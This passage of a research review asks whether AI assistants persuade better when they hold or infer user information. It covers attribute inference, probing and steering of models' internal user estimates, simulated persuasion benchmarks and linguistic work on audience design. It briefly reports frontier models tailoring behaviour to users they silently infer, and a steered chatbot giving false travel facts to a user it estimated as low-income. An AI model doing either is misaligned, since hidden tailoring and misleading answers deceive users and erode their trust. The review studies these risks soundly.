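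These reasons to expect small effects are stronger than the absence of a visible change in public opinion. If assistants moved millions of people by half a point each, nobody would notice without a comparison group. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers worked on the Levers study, describes the real-world impact as uncertain.

One reply is that the attention problem is smaller for an assistant people already use. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day. The nurse would not click on an advertisement about the merger, but she might ask her usual chatbot what the merger would mean for her husband. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older essay, argues that persuasion is limited mainly by how much personalized time one person can spend with another. Friends and partners probably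 influence people more than advertisements do. An AI no better at arguing than a person could therefore have a large effect if people spent enough time with it.

Repetition might also offset the fading of each effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Companion Piece* quotes a figure from the Levers study that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Suppose a conversation adds 10 points, 40% of any effect survives each month, and the person has one such conversation every month. The total effect straight after a conversation would be 10 points in the first month, 14 in the second and eventually about 16.7. This calculation is optimistic, because people may tire of the argument or come to agree so strongly that they can't move much further. The effect could build up this way without any personal information, so evidence that long use makes people easier to influence would not by itself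 show a gain from personalization.

Mowshowitz expects the gain from personalization to grow as developers find better ways to use personal information. He also expects companies to use that information mainly to keep people engaged. These expectations could be connected, because personalization might help a persuader get attention even if it doesn't improve the argument. Suppose mentioning dialysis makes people such as the nurse twice as likely to start a conversation about the merger. The campaign's total effect would double, although each conversation would be no more persuasive. Experiments that pay everyone to take part remove the decision to start a conversation, so they can't detect this gain.

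### How to detect a gain that builds over time

A better test would follow consenting users of an ordinary assistant for six months and randomly give memory to some of their assistants. Apart from the memory itself, everyone would have the same model and instructions, to avoid the ambiguity in the first day of the DeepMind trial. In each group, the assistant would argue for set positions on harmless local issues with some users and not mention those issues to the others. A separate monthly survey would measure the gain from memory.

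How that gain changes over time would matter more than its average. If memory only gives the model a head start, the gain should appear early and then stay level or shrink, as the assistant without memory learns the same things from each conversation. If the model gets better at choosing arguments as its record grows, the gain should grow too. A gain that grew by 0.1 points a week would be below 0.1 points after five days, and detecting it would take more than 350,000 people per group under the assumptions used earlier. After 26 weeks it would be 2.6 points, and about 520 people per group would be enough for each comparison of persuaded users. Subtracting the change among users who heard no arguments would require more people.

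The researchers would also need to record how often people talked to the assistant. If memory led people to use the assistant more, it could increase total persuasion even if each conversation was no more persuasive. Fixing the number of conversations for some participants would separate the effect of more frequent use from any change in how persuasive each conversation was.

At the end of the study, researchers could erase the assistant's memory for a random half of the users who had it, then have the assistant argue for a position on a new issue with everyone. If it persuaded that half less than the half whose memory was kept, the stored information was still contributing. If it persuaded both halves equally well, and better than users whose assistant had never had memory, the advantage would come from trust or habits built in the earlier conversations, and switching memory off at that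 point would not remove it.

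## Tests of what models infer about users without being told

An assistant with an empty memory can still infer things about its user from the next few messages. What people write depends partly on who they are, so a model that has learned which words tend to occur together has also learned something about who tends to write them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. Weaker clues can also add up. The retired nurse's "PRN" hints at her job, and a remark about starting on the wards in the 1970s would give a rough age.

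### Guessing attributes from text

Staab and colleagues ran a large early test of this ability on models that are now several generations old. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine models to guess up to eight attributes of each writer. GPT-4 did best, guessing correctly on its first try 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income.

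The "correct" answers were the researchers' own judgements. They read each profile, could see forum names that the models couldn't, and used a search engine for the hardest cases. They kept only the labels they were reasonably certain of, which left 1,066 out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each profile). The 85.5% therefore covers only the quarter of the attributes that a careful human reader could also work out, and GPT-4 may have done much worse on the rest.

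*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) compared a model's guesses about users with what those users reported about themselves. In February 2026, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages that stated demographic facts outright, then had Llama-3.3-70B guess from the rest. They scored the guesses with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses members of a group or wrongly adds people to it. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the signal for country and gender was present in the first 5% of a person's history.

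Country may have been easier to infer than the score suggests. The filter checked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so messages that named a city may have remained. A history written in Portuguese also points to Brazil.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that users who raised technical topics were men, that those with technical skill were Western, that those fluent in English were American, and that those with contemporary interests were young. As a result, it classified half of the women as men and didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A persuader that relied on such guesses would send many people messages that didn't suit them.

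Models can also infer more sensitive facts. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred attributes, and for 74.6% of those related to mental health itself. However, the 240 conversations were synthetic, and invented users may reveal more consistent clues than real ones.

In all three studies, the researchers asked a model to guess. Nobody makes that request in an ordinary chat, so the results show what a model can infer when asked, but not whether it makes such inferences while answering a question about apixaban. Finding that out requires looking at the model's activations.

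### Reading and changing an internal estimate

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display that shows people what a chatbot estimates about them. The display relies on linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read an attribute off a model's activations. They worked with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model whose activations anyone can inspect.

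Training a probe requires conversations with users whose traits are known. Few suitable real conversations were available, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They fed each conversation to the model, added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word. These activations consist of 5,120 numbers at each layer, or processing stage.

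The probe then learns a weight for each activation. To recognize older adults, for example, training finds weights that make the weighted sum high for older adults and low for everyone else. If x is the list of activations and θ the list of weights, the estimated probability is p = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any sum into a value between 0 and 1. With only two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the sum would be 2.5 and the probability about 0.92. The researchers then tested the probes on the 20% of the conversations they had kept out of training.

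Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. These are closer to an ordinary chat, in which nobody prompts the model to think about the user's age. They were slightly less accurate but worked better for changing the model's answers:

| Attribute | Accuracy with the added sentence | Accuracy without it | Success in changing answers |
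|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender (two groups) | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Education (three groups) | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status (three groups) | 97% | 95% | 97% |

To change an answer, the researchers added a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's activations while it was writing. This shifted its internal state towards, for example, "older adult" without changing the conversation. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it and generated two answers to each question, with opposite settings. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its setting. It was right at least 93% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

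Some changes affected facts as well as style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The estimates were less accurate for real people. In a study with 19 participants, most of them students or researchers, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

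### Whether probes find a model of the user

A probe can score highly because the text contains obvious clues to the user's attribute. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested this by training a classifier on short sequences of text from the same conversations, with no access to Llama's activations. The classifier reached 92% to 98%, about as high as the probes. Chen and colleagues had told the models that wrote the conversations to make each one reflect the user's attribute, so such clues were probably common.

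Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room for improvement it uses:

(probe accuracy − text-only accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − text-only accuracy)

If the text-only classifier scored 96%, the probe 97% and the best possible score were 100%, the probe would have closed a quarter of the gap between the text-only score and the best possible one. But that gap is only four points, so a small error in the text-only score could greatly change that fraction. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal estimate of the user.

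Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate in later layers, which suggested to them that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But later layers might just arrange the same clues in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. A better test would train the probes on one kind of conversation and test them on another, so that familiar wording helps less. The accuracy of Garg's text-only classifier fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's. Probes that stayed near 95% after the same switch would be much stronger evidence that they pick up more than the raw text.

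The steering results don't depend on how accurate the probes are. They show that Llama's answers change when researchers push its activations towards "low income", but not that the model had already estimated the user's income. The push might work much like adding the word "budget" to the user's question.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted user estimates from three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They had no facts about the users, so they asked each model multiple-choice questions about the person in the conversation. The questions covered 13 attributes, including trust in AI and the kind of evidence a person prefers, which could be more useful to a persuader than age.

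The researchers then compressed the activations from the end of each conversation into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the copy's answers about the user were similar to the original's. In Llama, editing the 128 numbers flipped 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for random changes of the same size. The same edits also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes, so the estimates of different attributes were not fully separate.

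This work also suggests that results from invented users carry over poorly to real ones. Probes trained on prompts with explicit cues about the user scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts. They scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on estimates from natural text, while probes trained on natural text scored 0.70 to 0.72. But Holmov and colleagues used random vectors as the lower baseline, which is easier to beat than a text-only classifier, so Garg's question remains open for these models too.

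### From an internal estimate to a persuasive answer

An estimate in a model's activations might not affect its answers, and even if it does, it might not make them more convincing. For example, a chatbot might estimate that the nurse is about 70 and use shorter sentences, which may not change her view of the merger.

Evidence that models can recover attributes from text is strong, especially for gender and country, but it is less clear that they form such estimates unasked. The steering experiments show that changing an internal estimate can change answers, at least in small open models and when the steering is strong enough. The effects went well beyond travel advice. Changing the estimate of a user's intent also changed how often Llama refused harmful requests. For frontier models, Holmov and colleagues cite *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026),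 which found that models adjust their behaviour to the user they infer but rarely mention doing so. If a chatbot doesn't mention any inference about its user, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't made one.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Holmov and colleagues tested whether the changed answers were more persuasive. Ten of the 19 people who used the dashboard linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had estimated their attributes. Greater trust could make the chatbot's advice more influential, but these participants were shown its estimates, which ordinary users never see.

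The closest evidence from real persuasion is the undisclosed Reddit experiment, in which comments based on inferred attributes were about as persuasive as generic ones. But the model that wrote the generic comments could also infer things about the poster from the post, so the result doesn't show how much a model's own inferences help it persuade.

An experiment could measure how much these estimates help a model persuade by changing them during live conversations. All participants would talk with the same open model, which would argue for the hospital merger. Researchers would leave the model's activations unchanged for one group. For a second group, they would keep replacing the model's estimate of the user with its estimate of a randomly chosen stranger. A third group would get an equally large but irrelevant change, because any interference might make the answers worse. If the stranger's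 estimate reduced persuasion more than the irrelevant change did, an accurate estimate must have been helping. The leakage between attributes would make it hard to tell which part of the estimate mattered.

### Persuading simulated listeners

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model as the listener. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated listener, or client, a profile that includes personality and speaking style. Such profiles were mostly missing from earlier work, which includes ToMAP (2025), a method that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make persuaders more aware of their opponent.

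The benchmark, published in June 2026, has three kinds of task: debates from ChangeMyView, psychological consultations and everyday requests such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the client and also scored each conversation on nine-point scales for quality, how well the persuader adapted to the client, and how far the client's opinion or behaviour changed. The persuader had three turns and normally couldn't see the client's profile. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models, with an average effect score of 5.79.

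Giving the persuaders the client's profile raised their effect scores by 18.24% on average. The researchers also told them to plan their approach around it before replying, so the gain may come partly from planning. Further tests gave two of the persuaders a profile that another model had inferred from the conversation, or one that was as unlike the client as possible. These are the effect scores when DeepSeek-v3.2 was also the persuader:

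| Profile given to the persuader | Debate | Consultation | Everyday request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 5.25 | 3.34 |
| Wrong | 5.17 | 5.44 | 3.08 |
| Inferred by a specially trained model | 5.70 | 5.64 | 3.82 |
| True | 5.87 | 5.50 | 4.53 |

Han and colleagues attribute the gain to accurate information, because the wrong profile made little difference on average. The results for everyday requests support this, since only the true profile helped there. The debate results are less clear, because the wrong profile produced about a third of the gain from the true one, and the judge rated conversations with the wrong profile as better adapted to the client than those without a profile (5.60 against 4.80). In the consultations, the inferred profile even scored higher than the true one.

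The inferred profiles were not much closer to the truth than the wrong ones, which were chosen to be as different from it as possible. In the debates, the inferred profiles scored 52.4 and the wrong ones 47.3 on a similarity measure where 100 is a perfect match. Han and colleagues suggest that the inferred profiles may have captured the few details that mattered. But having any profile to plan around, even an inaccurate one, may also help a persuader sound attentive.

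The benchmark's own checks show that the weakest part of the simulation is the simulated client, which is not good at predicting whose mind will change. When the judge scored complete ChangeMyView conversations, including the person's real final reply, it ranked the successful conversation above the unsuccessful one in 96% of pairs. When the client wrote the final reply instead, the judge's scores ranked only 66.9% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

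A comparison with human clients involved only five people and 50 conversations. The judge's effect scores for human and simulated clients correlated at about 0.45. The comparison used a single persuader, whose access to the profile did not vary, so it can't show whether the 18% gain would occur with people.

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) used three models to simulate groups of people discussing 50 controversial statements with one another and with an AI. In mixed groups, an AI instructed to disagree changed the average rating by 0.123 points on a five-point scale when it had no information about the person, and by 0.211 when it had a profile. A profile made no clear difference when the AI was instructed to stay neutral.

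The result suggests that personal information might make a model more influential when it takes a side but not when it is neutral, a hypothesis researchers could test on people. The researchers measured the size of each change but not whether opinions moved towards the AI's position, so the result isn't evidence of persuasion.

In the same simulation, giving the disagreeing AI the person's stated opinion and reasons helped less than giving it the profile, and less than giving it nothing (0.098). This may be because the people were simulated. A model playing a religious, conservative man has little to go on except that description, so an argument built from the same description is likely to suit him. A real person may have reasons that no such description covers, as the nurse does.

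Simulated clients in Ψ-Bench have richer profiles, but the problem is similar. If a profile describes someone as "results-oriented" and the persuader promises quick results, the client and the judge can both recognize the match. Real people may not notice such a match, or may dislike it, as the flood-barrier trial suggests. In the Levers study, personal data increased persuasion by about 5%, compared with 18% in Ψ-Bench. The scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is in the direction expected if simulated listeners reward visible tailoring more than people do. Running the benchmark's four profile conditions on human participants, and asking their opinions before and after, would test this directly.

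## Research on how speakers adapt to their listeners

People also form impressions of their listeners from small clues and choose their words accordingly. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists studied this long before chatbots existed, mainly to explain how people understand one another. Some adaptation may be part of using language well. If speakers can't choose good words without estimating what a listener knows, a model that stopped making such estimates would explain badly, whether or not it also became less persuasive.

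### Common ground

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that speakers take some information for granted whenever they make a statement in a conversation. Once the listener accepts the statement, the speaker can take that for granted too. Stalnaker called this growing stock of shared information common ground. When the nurse says "the dialysis clinic is moving", she assumes her listener knows which clinic she means. She can then say "it'll be further away", because her listener knows from the first sentence what "it" refers to.

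To state what it takes for people to know that they share something, Herbert Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language*, uses a definition from the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose the nurse tells a new neighbour, "I was a nurse for forty years." Her former job is common ground between them if three conditions hold:

1. Both of them have the information that she made the remark.
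2. The remark indicates to each of them that both have that information.
3. The remark indicates to both of them that she was a nurse.

Other theorists defined common ground as an endless chain in which one person knows something, the other knows that the first knows it, the first knows that the other knows this, and so on. Clark objects that nobody could keep track of such a chain. The first four steps alone contain 30 statements for two people and 120 for three.

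The second condition rules out secret knowledge. Sherlock Holmes might see from the calluses on a man's thumb that he is a shoemaker, but Clark points out that the man's trade isn't common ground unless the shoemaker realizes what Holmes has noticed. Likewise, a chatbot that uses an attribute it has inferred silently, or read in a file the user has never heard of, is modelling its audience but going beyond common ground.

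Clark divides common ground into two kinds. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as English speakers, New Zealanders or eye doctors. Two nurses who know they are both nurses can say "PRN" without explaining it. A teacher can assume that a nurse knows such abbreviations but can't use them himself. Personal common ground comes from what two people have seen, done or said together. Clark compares the memory needed for the first kind to an encyclopedia and the memory needed for the second to a diary.

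A conversation adds to people's shared knowledge only if they check that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this grounding. If Alan complains to Barbara about "my dogs", meaning his feet, they have to reach a shared belief that this is what he means. Barbara might laugh, suggest that he sit down, or ask "What dogs?", and each response gives Alan evidence about whether she understood.

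### Audience design

Speakers use common ground to fit their words to particular listeners, which psychologists call audience design. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, argue that listeners depend on audience design to work out what a speaker means. A listener assumes that the speaker chose words that this particular listener could interpret as intended.

In one experiment, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. He asked some students, "You know who this man is, don't you?" All of them took "this man" to be Reagan. He asked others, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?" Only two of these 20 students thought he meant Reagan. The words "this man" fitted both people equally well, so the students must have used the researcher's apparent expectations to decide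 whom he meant. A speaker who expects you to recognize the man is probably asking about the president, while one who doubts it is probably asking about the budget director.

Because listeners reason this way, poor audience design can mislead them as well as waste their time. If the chatbot starts its answer about apixaban by explaining what blood thinners are for, the nurse may wonder whether the new drug has a different purpose. A speaker who ignored listeners altogether would keep giving them such false hints.

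Speakers sometimes adapt to their listeners in ways that have little to do with being understood. The sociolinguist Allan Bell, in *Language Style as Audience Design* (1984), compared recordings of the same New Zealand newsreaders on two radio stations. They pronounced the "t" in words like "writer" almost as a "d" more often on the station with the less elite audience. The kind of script was the same on both stations, so Bell attributed the difference to the audience. Listeners to both stations would have understood either pronunciation. Adjusting an accent may make a speaker seem friendlier or more familiar, which could help a persuader but is unnecessary for explaining the news.

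### Finding shorter names for abstract figures

The best-known experiments on common ground ask two people to identify objects that have no ordinary names. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, gave eight pairs of students identical sets of 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made from seven geometric shapes. A screen separated the partners, and one, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in a certain order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times with the same figures in new orders.

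In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the description was "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs remained accurate, placing only 2% of the figures wrongly. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) give an example of a larger drop from the same experiment, in which a pair needed 54 words for one figure, then 11 and eventually 4.

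Matchers helped create the names. When one director said "the rabbit", the matcher answered only "Uh-", and the director added that it was asleep with its head pointing down. Matchers asked for more description, as this one did, for 36% of the figures in the first round. In the simplest exchange, the director named a figure and the matcher accepted the name. Such exchanges accounted for 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the last.

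Part of the saving has a simpler explanation. As the pair placed more cards, fewer figures remained that could be confused with each other, so the last ones needed less description. In the first round, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive card. In the sixth round, they used only 0.4 fewer words per card, although the number of remaining cards fell at the same rate. By then the pair had names that worked however many figures were left.

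Practice at describing shapes can't fully explain the shortening either. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply. Susan Brennan and Clark later found that the names speakers use depend partly on who their partner is. In their 1996 experiments, speakers who had grown used to a specific name often kept using it with the same partner even when a simpler word would have been enough. They returned to the simpler word sooner with a new partner.

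The researchers gave neither partner a profile of the other. The partners shared a language and a university, and they worked out everything else from each other's replies. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the value of responsiveness, at least in a task where each description has one right answer and the partners want the same result.

### Locals, strangers and experts

Speakers can also recognize what a listener knows from how the listener talks. In an experiment by Isaacs and Clark (1987), 32 pairs arranged 16 postcards of New York landmarks. Only some participants knew the city, and nobody told them whether their partner did. In one pair, the director described a card as a tall building with a pointed top and called it "Citicorp Center". The matcher didn't react to the name and asked whether the picture showed the building from its base. Using the name revealed the director's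 local knowledge, while the matcher's reply suggested a lack of it. After two postcards, people could tell New Yorkers from others 85% of the time.

Speakers then adjusted to what their partners knew, and two postcards were enough for them to start. People who knew the city relied less on names with partners who didn't, and they taught those partners some of the names, which made later descriptions more efficient.

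Other clues, such as accent, are less reliable. Clark recounts an experiment by Krauss and Sam Glucksberg in which a student asked people in Boston for directions to a nearby department store. When he spoke with a local accent, people kept their directions short. When he added that he was from out of town, they described more landmarks and explained how to recognize the store. They gave equally detailed directions when he left out that remark but imitated a rural Missouri accent. Clark adds that people with non-local accents often complain about being treated as visitors in places where they have lived for years. Inferring what people know from the group they seem to belong to can therefore go wrong in the same way as Llama's stereotyped guesses about ChatGPT users.

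People judge groups as a whole more accurately. Susan Fussell and Krauss showed students at Columbia University pictures of 15 public figures and asked how many of their fellow students could identify each one. The students' estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true rates, which ranged from 93% for the actor and director Woody Allen to zero for the financier T. Boone Pickens. A speaker addressing Columbia students could therefore have judged well which figures needed explaining, without information about any individual student.

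The students overestimated how many others shared their knowledge. About half could name General Alexander Haig, and that half thought he was much easier to identify than the other half did.

### Whether speakers consider the listener from the start

That bias suggests that people may begin with what they know themselves and adjust for the listener afterwards. Horton and Keysar (1996) tested this in *When do speakers take into account common ground?* by having speakers describe objects on a screen to a listener. The speaker also saw a second object, which was sometimes hidden from the listener. The description "the small circle" helps if both people can see a larger circle beside it, but a listener who sees only one circle has nothing to compare it with.

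Speakers with enough time were more likely to describe an object by comparing it with a second one when the listener could see the second object too. Under time pressure, they made the comparison about equally often whether or not the listener could see it. Horton and Keysar conclude that speakers first plan a description without tailoring it to the listener, then check it for anything the listener couldn't follow, and that they have less chance to correct it when rushed.

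Horton and Gerrig (2005) suggest that much of speakers' adaptation to their listeners depends on ordinary memory. In their experiment, each speaker described picture cards to two listeners. Some speakers discussed birds and dogs with one listener and fish and frogs with the other, while the rest discussed all four kinds of animal with both. The first group adapted more to each listener in later descriptions, presumably because it was easier to remember who had seen what.

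Speakers may also give extra information when they aren't sure what a listener knows. In a 2007 experiment by Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar, speakers learned names for unfamiliar shapes, some together with their partner and some alone. Those who had learned most of the names together used more names that the partner had never heard, as if they were relying on a rough estimate of how much knowledge they shared. But when Daphna Heller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, speakers who used a name their partner didn't know almost always added a description that the partner could use instead.

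These results are evidence against the idea that people tailor every word from the outset. They don't show that adaptation is optional, since the uncorrected descriptions were worse for the listener. Horton and Keysar's experiment also tested only whether speakers accounted for what the listener could see at that moment. Hurried speakers still took other knowledge about the listener into account, such as which language the listener spoke.

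### Choosing words by probability

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses audience design as a formula. It treats a speaker as someone who prefers words from which the listener is likely to recover the intended meaning, but who also wants to save effort. The probability of choosing an utterance is proportional to

exp(α[log L(meaning | utterance) − cost])

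Here L is the probability that the listener recovers the meaning from the utterance, and cost is the effort of saying it. The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the highest-scoring utterance, from choosing at random when α is zero to always picking that utterance when α is very high.

Suppose a speaker wants to tell a listener that a patient had a heart attack. In this invented example, doctors understand "myocardial infarction" with probability 0.99 and lay listeners with probability 0.3. Both understand "heart attack" with probability 0.9 rather than 1 because people also use the phrase loosely. If α is 1 and neither phrase has a cost, the formula reduces to L, so the speaker chooses each phrase in proportion to how likely the listener is to understand it. With a lay listener, the speaker says "heart attack" with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

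| Listener | Understands "heart attack" | Understands "myocardial infarction" | Chance that the speaker says "heart attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay person | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Doctor | 0.90 | 0.99 | 48% |
| Either, equally likely | 0.90 | 0.645 | 58% |

The last row averages the two listeners' chances of understanding. Averaging the logarithms instead would give 62%, because this penalizes a phrase more heavily if some listeners rarely understand it. Either way, the speaker needs a value for L, so a speaker who knows nothing about the individual still has to assume some listener, as the writer of a generic message does.

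In the same example, a speaker with a very high α who knows nothing about the listener would always say "heart attack", and 90% of both groups would understand. Learning that the listener is a lay person would not change this, but learning that the listener is a doctor would raise understanding to 99%. If half of all listeners are doctors, knowing who is listening raises average understanding by 4.5 percentage points.

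A speaker could achieve the same gain without any information about the listener by saying both phrases, as Heller's speakers did when they added descriptions to names. This makes the sentence longer. If lay people understood the combination 90% of the time and doctors 99%, saying both would be the better choice as long as the formula's penalty for the extra words was below about 0.05.

Choosing a language is different, because no single choice works for everyone. Suppose half the listeners speak only English and half only Portuguese, and that each group understands its own language 95% of the time and the other 5%. A speaker who picked a language blindly would succeed half the time. Knowing the listener's language would raise this to 95%, a gain ten times as large as in the medical example. But a chatbot can identify the user's language from the first message, so it needs no profile.

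A reply can reveal specialist knowledge almost as quickly. In a hypothetical case, 40% of doctors but only 1% of lay people would ask whether a heart attack was an "NSTEMI", a technical name for one type. If the speaker first thought the listener was equally likely to be a doctor or a lay person, this question would raise the probability of a doctor to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01), or about 98%.

### How well language models build common ground

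Language models can already use the vocabularies of many communities, but tests have found them weak at grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues had models including GPT-4 write the next turn in human conversations involving emotional support, teaching and persuasion. They counted requests for clarification, acknowledgements and follow-up questions, and found these acts 77.5% less likely on average in the models' turns than in the human ones. Training on people's preferences between replies made such acts rarer, probably because someone comparing two single replies will often prefer one that answers immediately over one that asks a question, even if the question would lead to a better answer later.

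Asking fewer questions isn't always a fault, since a clear request needs no clarification. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a second project led by Shaikh, therefore examined records of people using assistants. The models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make follow-up requests. Early grounding failures predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. Difficult requests could cause both, so this correlation doesn't show how many breakdowns better grounding would prevent.

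Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, controlled for the difficulty of the request by giving 15 models the same tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces spread over several simulated turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. The models often guessed the missing details early and then kept relying on those guesses. People in the study by Horton and Keysar also started from poor assumptions, but they corrected them when they had time.

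Models have also failed to develop shorter names, unlike the students. In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested models that can process images on a repeated naming game. The models could often follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but they didn't shorten their own unless the researchers prompted them heavily. In 2025 Hua, Artzi and a colleague trained models on examples of people forming these shorthand conventions, and the models became better at forming them.

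Training can improve other parts of grounding too. *CollabLLM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for how its reply affected the rest of a simulated conversation, so asking questions first could increase its reward. In a study with 201 people, the method raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Neither this method nor the naming games required a stored profile of the user. The tests cover models from 2023 to early 2025, so current models may do better.

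In the persuasion trials, models from the same period changed people's opinions by several points even though they rarely checked what their listeners understood, so a large part of their effect probably didn't depend on careful grounding. Explanation may depend on it more, because a patient can accept a conclusion without following the argument for it but can't learn when to take a drug without understanding the instructions.

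### Which adaptation fluency needs

Fluent speech needs a shared language and a reasonable estimate of what the listener's community knows. Without these, listeners can't recover the meaning, or they draw false conclusions from what the speaker chose to explain. The estimate can be about a broad group. The Columbia students' accurate guesses suggest that a speaker who knows the population can make most listeners understand, and can reach many of the rest by adding a short explanation.

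What has already been said in a conversation matters at least as much as the speaker's first estimate of the listener, because it corrects errors in that estimate. It allowed pairs to replace 41 words with 8, and it showed within two postcards that a partner was unfamiliar with New York. A model that ignored what its user had just said couldn't resolve what "it" referred to. A ban on all audience modelling would therefore ruin ordinary conversation, but a ban on stored profiles would leave most of these abilities intact.

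Personality seems least necessary. Clark argues that traits such as extraversion are no use for establishing common ground, because a speaker can't infer from them which words or facts a listener shares. He also sees no evidence that people try to establish mutual beliefs about each other's traits. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it concerns being understood. Personality might still affect which tone someone enjoys or how long they keep listening, but neither the card task nor the postcard task measured these effects.

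Demographic attributes are harder to classify. Clark's list of communities includes occupation, education, residence, religion, politics, ethnicity, age group and gender, and GPT-4 received nearly all of these in the trial by Hackenburg and Margetts. For explaining, a person's occupation is an imperfect substitute for knowing what they understand. A nurse who spent forty years in psychiatry may know little about blood thinners. The chatbot would learn more by asking her whether she has used warfarin than from her job title, and her answer would also become common ground.

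## Trials of tutoring and what a learner model adds

A tutor repeatedly asks questions like the one about warfarin and uses the answers to update its learner model, which may cover the skills the student has mastered, the mistakes they make and how much help they need. Tutoring programs had learner models decades before today's chatbots, so researchers have long studied whether adapting to a student's knowledge improves learning. Trials of language-model tutors are newer, and few of them vary the information the tutor has about the student.

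### How a program estimates what a student knows

Many tutoring programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It treats each skill as either mastered or not, and updates the probability of mastery after every answer. It needs four numbers for each skill, shown here with invented values:

- **Prior mastery (0.4):** the probability that the student has the skill before starting.
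- **Slip (0.1):** the probability that a student who has the skill answers wrongly anyway.
- **Guess (0.2):** the probability that a student who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway.
- **Learning rate (0.1):** the probability that a student who lacks the skill acquires it from one practice question.

Suppose the retired nurse is learning what to do about a missed dose of apixaban, and she answers the first question correctly. The probability that she had the skill and didn't slip is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probability that she lacked it and guessed is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The probability that she has mastered the skill is therefore

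0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

She may also have learned from the question itself, so the program adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25 and gets 0.775. A second correct answer would raise the estimate to about 0.945, just short of 0.95, a common threshold for moving on. A wrong answer instead would lower it to 0.37, slightly below where it started.

The program can also check the estimate by using it to predict answers. With an estimate of 0.775, the nurse should get the next question right with probability 0.775 × 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.2, or about 74%. If students with that estimate answer correctly only half the time, the four numbers are wrong.

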